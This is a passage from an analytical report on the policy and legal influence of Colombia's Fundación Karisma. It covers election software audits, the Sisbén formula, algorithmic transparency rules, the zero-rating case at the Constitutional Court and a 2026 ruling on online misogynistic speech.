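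The 2026 audit is best seen as a response to pressure from Karisma and others. In 2022, the Carter Center also recommended independent audits of software quality and security, and proposed that the authorities and parties agree beforehand on what to publish. A detailed audit followed by a short public summary is closer to that advice than to Karisma's. The Registraduría has moved least on Karisma's most distinctive demand, which was to make the audit reports themselves public.

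### The Sisbén and its secret formula

The DNP has faced less of this public pressure. Sisbén interviewers ask households about matters such as housing, education and work, and a formula uses the answers to estimate each household's capacity to earn. This estimate places the household in group A (extreme poverty), B (moderate poverty), C (at risk of poverty) or D (neither poor nor at risk). Each social programme then decides which groups and subgroups to accept.

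In *Experimentando con la pobreza* (2020), Karisma criticized the secrecy of the formula, the sharing of data and the difficulty of correcting records. These problems make each other worse. A family that moves from group B to group C can lose a benefit without knowing which answer caused the move. If the cause is a mistake in another institution's record, the family has to discover that the record exists and then find out who can change it.

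The DNP could let an independent reviewer examine the formula, or explain to a household which facts determined its group, without publishing every weight. A serious argument for keeping the weights secret is that people would adjust their answers if they knew how much each one counted. Secrecy does nothing to help someone whose record is wrong.

In 2024 Karisma took part in the consultation on the decree for the RUI, the new income register. The register could make the old problems worse because it depends on combining information from many sources. It is unclear whether the government changed the final decree in response to Karisma's comments, so they count only as participation, not influence. According to Karisma, the formula was still confidential in August 2025, and there is no sign that the DNP has released it since.

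### CoronApp's source code and the rules for public algorithms

A court case has given critics of secret formulas a better legal argument. Juan Carlos Upegui went to court for access to the source code of CoronApp, the pandemic app in which Karisma had found security flaws. In ruling T-067 of 2025, the Constitutional Court held that algorithmic transparency is an essential element of the right of access to public information, according to a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, *Principio de Transparencia Algorítmica en el sector público* (2025). The principle fits what Karisma had long argued about election software, but it is not clear that Karisma's arguments influenced the judges' reasoning.

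Later that year the inspector general, who heads the Procuraduría, and the ombudswoman drafted a joint directive on the subject. Karisma's *Comentarios* (2025) responded in August. Two important questions were whether copyright should be a guiding principle and whether public bodies should have to do impact assessments. Copyright matters because the Registraduría had cited a supplier's intellectual property to justify its silence about Disproel's code. An impact assessment would make an agency look for possible harm before using a system on people.

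The two officials issued the final text, Procuraduría General de la Nación and Defensoría del Pueblo's *Estándares sobre transparencia algorítmica para los sistemas algorítmicos utilizados por el Estado* (2025), on 30 September. The final title uses "standards" where the draft used "guidelines", which doesn't show that the duties became stricter. It is still unclear whether the officials followed Karisma's recommendations on copyright or impact assessments, so the directive is not yet evidence of Karisma's influence.

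The directive, number 007 of 2025, applies to the bodies covered by Colombia's transparency law, including public authorities such as the DNP and the Registraduría, so Karisma could use it to challenge the secrecy of both the Sisbén and the scrutiny software. Some agencies have begun to respond. The Agencia de Renovación del Territorio, which is responsible for developing areas affected by the armed conflict, states in its *Algorithmic Transparency Declaration* that it uses no algorithmic or automated decision systems. Complying would be harder for the DNP, which would have to explain a formula that it has kept confidential for years.

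Karisma also complained that the government had allowed too little time for comments on its national AI policy, which became CONPES document 4144 of 2025. It is unclear whether the final document took up any of Karisma's points. Invima, the food and medicines regulator, now lists the policy and the joint directive among the rules that apply to its work.

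## How do courts, officials, other organisations and the press regard its work?

The Constitutional Court treats Karisma as worth hearing, but in two recent cases it did not follow Karisma's main advice. In 2025 it struck down a rule on mobile internet plans that Karisma had asked it to keep, with limits. In 2026 it rejected the view of free expression that Karisma and three other organisations had given at the Court's request. Officials have said little about Karisma in public, and no independent body seems to have evaluated its work as a whole.

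### The zero-rating case

Many Colombian mobile plans include a fixed amount of data but do not count the data used by certain apps towards the limit, a practice called zero rating. According to figures from the telecoms regulator, 64.1% of the prepaid plans on sale in December 2021 included such apps, most commonly WhatsApp.

Article 56 of Law 1450 of 2011 establishes net neutrality, which bars internet providers from blocking lawful content or discriminating arbitrarily between websites and apps. One sentence in the article let providers tailor offers to market segments and to customers' "profiles of use and consumption", and said this was not discrimination. In November 2021 Ana Bejarano Ricaurte, Emmanuel Vargas Penagos and Vanessa López Ochoa asked the Court to strike that sentence down. Bejarano and Vargas are co-directors of El Veinte, an organisation of lawyers who defend free expression.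 The three argued that free apps steer people towards whatever the operators have chosen, and that profiling customers invades their privacy.

In a written opinion sent on 4 May 2022, *Intervención expediente D-14516* (Botero Cabrera, Moreno Arocha and colleagues, 2022), Karisma asked the Court to keep the exception but limit it. Under its proposal, operators could still tailor offers if customers had enough information to choose freely and the plans did not discriminate arbitrarily between apps. The Court would forbid exclusive deals, payments by app companies for free access, and free access to an operator's own services. It would also remove the wording about customer profiles, because this allowed operators to sort people using sensitive data. Karisma asked the judges to strike down the whole exception if they did not want to set conditions.

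The opinion uses WhatsApp to show how zero rating affects choice. In early 2021 WhatsApp announced a new privacy policy that would let it share some user data with commercial partners. Users could in theory refuse and move to another app, but that app would use up data they had paid for. Many therefore stayed, and it is hard to call that free consent. Botero Cabrera and colleagues still accepted that zero rating helped some people get online.

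Karisma was more critical of the existing plans when it spoke at the Court's hearing in November 2022. Its *Intervención dentro del proceso D-14516* denies that plans with operator-chosen apps help connect people at all. The less money customers have, the more the free apps determine what they see. Karisma contrasted these plans with harmless ones, such as free data between 1 and 5 a.m. that customers could use for anything. It also disagreed with the plaintiffs, whom it understood to want a ban on every kind of zero rating. In practice the two sides were closer than this suggests, since Karisma told the judges that the harmless kind did not yet exist in Colombia.

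The Court announced ruling C-206 of 2025 on 29 May. As the Corte Constitucional's *Comunicado 24* (2025) explains, the majority struck down the entire sentence because it failed a strict proportionality test. The plaintiffs had wanted this result, and Karisma had asked for it only as a fallback. The judges delayed the ruling's effect until one year after its full text was published, to give operators, the regulator and Congress time to adjust.

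The majority's reasoning was closer to Karisma's position than the result suggests. It objected to operators choosing which content was free, but still allowed them to offer extra data for unrestricted browsing, temporary discounts, or special rates for students and poor customers. It also agreed with Karisma that protecting free expression and connecting poor people were not really in conflict. But these arguments were common in the international debate, and the plaintiffs have a better claim to credit for the outcome than Karisma. El Cronista's *La Corte en guerra con Carlos Slim y Mark Zuckerberg* credits Bejarano with driving the lawsuit.

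Karisma's more distinctive requests had less success. The reasons the Court announced do not include Karisma's privacy objection to customer profiles. In written answers to the Court's questions for the hearing, Karisma also said that operators would need to publish comparable information about their plans, but the Court did not order anything similar. The judges mention interveners in the press release without naming any, and it is unclear whether they cite Karisma in the full ruling. On the present evidence, pressure from Karisma and others contributed to the change.

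### The case against the ruling

Three judges, Paola Meneses, Miguel Polo and Juan Carlos Cortés, dissented. They pointed out that the sentence did not mention zero rating and allowed many kinds of offer, so the majority had removed a general permission because of one use of it. They would have let the regulators examine harmful plans case by case.

The dissenters worried mainly about cost. They noted that 76% of Colombian mobile users had prepaid plans and spent an average of 10,216 pesos a month. They argued that many of these people might have no connection at all if they couldn't have a limited one. They also thought small operators would lose a way of competing with large ones. Mobile data use had grown in India after a ban on zero rating, but the dissenters attributed this to a new operator's steep price cuts.

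Critics outside the Court made related points. *Between Digital Equality and Effective Access*, an article published by the legal directory Chambers, calls the majority's use of net neutrality rigid. *Sentencia C-206/25*, a commentary in EAFIT University's repository, argues that operators already respected the principle.

The majority replied that it had found no conclusive evidence that a ban would widen the digital divide. Plans with free apps were not necessarily the cheapest, and in countries that had restricted such plans, operators had competed by lowering data prices or giving away data for any use. Fundación Karisma had also told the judges in 2022 that nearly every Colombian operator offered the same free apps, so the apps no longer helped any of them stand out. Karisma expected that without zero rating, people would choose a mobile plan as they choose a home connection, by price,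 speed and coverage.

The dissenters are right that foreign experience is weak evidence about Colombian prices, but they had little evidence of their own that prices would rise. Granting Karisma's main request would have addressed their complaint that the ruling was too broad, but not their complaint about cost, because it too would have ended free access to apps chosen by the operator. It is unclear what has happened to prices since the ruling.

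### The opinion the Court asked for

In June 2025 the Court asked Karisma for advice. A woman the judges call Daniela, to protect her identity, had sued a YouTuber over videos in which he accused her of fraud, insulted her and published her personal data. Two lower courts had rejected her case, saying it lacked constitutional relevance. Karisma answered jointly with El Veinte, FLIP (a Colombian press freedom foundation) and CELE (a research centre on free expression at the University of Palermo in Argentina).

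Their argument relies on the American Convention on Human Rights, which requires governments to prohibit advocacy of hatred that incites violence. Governments may penalise other discriminatory speech after publication, but only under a clear law, for a legitimate purpose, and as far as is necessary and proportionate. In *Concepto solicitado por la Corte Constitucional*, Vargas Penagos, Urrego Aguilera and colleagues (2025) applied six factors from United Nations guidance, including the speaker's intent, the size of the audience and the likelihood of violence. They concluded that the statements they had seen did not appear to amount to incitement and could, in principle, be protected speech. The judges would then have to weigh the YouTuber's freedom of expression against Daniela's rights.

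This left the organisations open to the criticism that they were taking online violence against women too lightly. They answered that misogynistic speech does serious harm and that states must combat it. But they feared that a broad category of prohibited speech would also include satire and harsh criticism, and that people would censor themselves.

The judges took the opposite view on 1 June 2026. In the Corte Constitucional's *Sentencia T-158 de 2026* (2026), they classed the videos as misogynistic hate speech, which the constitution does not protect, so there was nothing to weigh. They relied on a 2024 ruling that certain attacks on women are prohibited speech. They ordered the YouTuber to delete the material, retract his claims and apologise. The Defensoría del Pueblo, the ombudsman's office, had also given an opinion. The judges adopted its description of the videos as a pattern of violence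 and credited it by name.

The two sides disagreed partly because they had seen different evidence. The organisations received an anonymised court order with a handful of quotations and no links to the videos, and they warned that they could not reach a complete conclusion from it. The judges added 11 videos and 16 images to the file, including sexualised montages of Daniela's face. Seeing the full file might not have resolved the disagreement, because the judges did not share the organisations' view that outright prohibition should be reserved for incitement to violence.

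The organisations had more success on remedies, mostly where they had asked the Court to show restraint. They opposed financial compensation, and the Court's summary of its orders includes none, although Daniela had asked for three months' minimum wage. They also opposed any order requiring platforms to monitor users' posts. The judges took the milder step of inviting platforms to create a reporting channel for digital gender violence and urging them to treat misogyny as hate speech. The judges' summary does not connect either choice to the joint opinion.

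They had advised the judges not to repeat earlier appeals to Congress to regulate digital gender violence, but the judges repeated those from 2022 and 2023. The ruling also puts pressure on Karisma's work in Congress, where it had campaigned against a bill on the subject that lapsed in 2024. Karisma can fairly say it objected to that particular text, but the Court wants Congress to return to the question.

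The judges' request is still good evidence of Karisma's standing, because they chose whom to ask and described the joint opinion in some detail before rejecting its central argument. They consulted the Defensoría in the same way, and it had a far more visible effect on the result.

### What officials have said

Ministers and registrars have said little publicly about Karisma. Most of their known reactions are known only through Karisma's own reports, so their tone is hard to judge. The best sign of approval is Karisma's joint presentation with MinTIC and the victims' agency in 2017. Talk of legal action over its early tests is the clearest sign of hostility.

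The Registraduría accredited Karisma's staff as auditors in 2022 but gave them very little access to the code, so the accreditation is weak evidence that it respects Karisma's work.

International bodies have been more openly appreciative. The OECD has recognised Karisma's reporting route through MinTIC as good practice, and it consulted Karisma for *Going Digital in Colombia*, its 2019 review of the country's digital policy. Such reviews draw on many companies, agencies and civil society groups, so the consultation is weak evidence that the reviewers took Karisma's advice.

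### Allies, an award and the missing evaluation

Index on Censorship, a British free-expression group, gave Karisma its digital activism award in 2019. It praised Karisma's mix of research, advocacy and digital tools, and its use of humour against online abuse, including a set of digital "stamps" for marking abusive posts. The award is a sign of respect from people who know the field, but Index was judging the campaigns and did not set out to measure whether Colombian officials had changed what they did.

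Karisma's partners also think well enough of it to sign documents with it. Vargas of El Veinte signed the 2025 opinion with Karisma's staff, even though El Veinte's directors had argued for a stricter result than Karisma in the zero-rating case. That disagreement makes it less likely that Vargas signed out of habit. The two organisations are still allies, however, and an opinion that Karisma co-wrote cannot count as an outside assessment of Karisma.

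There seems to be no independent evaluation or dedicated academic study of Karisma's influence, but outsiders have checked individual pieces of its work. Access Now's check of the CoronApp flaw and the Carter Center's doubts about the 2022 election audits are evidence that Karisma's technical criticism was sound.

Criticism that names Karisma also appears rare. Most objections are to positions it shares with others, such as its opposition to free apps or narrow definition of prohibited speech. Karisma may have few opponents, or they may prefer to answer a better-known organisation or the plaintiff in a case.

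### Columns, quotations and press attention

Carolina Botero has been a regular newspaper columnist, notably in *El Espectador*, one of Colombia's main national dailies. A column lets her choose her subject and explain technical disputes at length, which a short quotation in a news story rarely allows. It shows that editors considered her worth reading, but not whether the officials she wrote about agreed. Reporters use other Karisma staff as expert sources, especially on government apps and election software.

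Karisma's own counts give only a rough idea of this presence. It counted "appearances" for 2020 and "exchanges" for 2023, which may differ, so the lower figure for 2023 does not prove that interest fell. The counts also do not distinguish a passing quotation from a story based on Karisma's research.

It is difficult to find a case in which press coverage clearly led officials to act. Karisma's private warning about CoronApp explains the repairs better than the publicity does. The internet failures during the 2021 protests are a more promising example. Karisma raised the alarm publicly that year, and in its *Comentarios sobre PL internet solidario* (2025) it writes that this "ended in" a Constitutional Court decision (T-372 of 2023) giving more protection to internet access during demonstrations. The order of events fits this claim, but the ruling came two years later, and judges decide on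 the case before them. The public alarm may have helped start the dispute without affecting the Court's decision.

Public criticism has also failed to produce a response. The Registraduría, for example, kept sending observers late invitations for two months after Karisma published its complaints about them in March 2022. Similar bills also keep coming before Congress despite Karisma's warnings. Karisma says it warned in 2021 about a bill with vague powers to filter and block online content, and in 2024 about another that would have let the telecoms regulator decide which content could affect children. In 2025 it warned about another similar bill.
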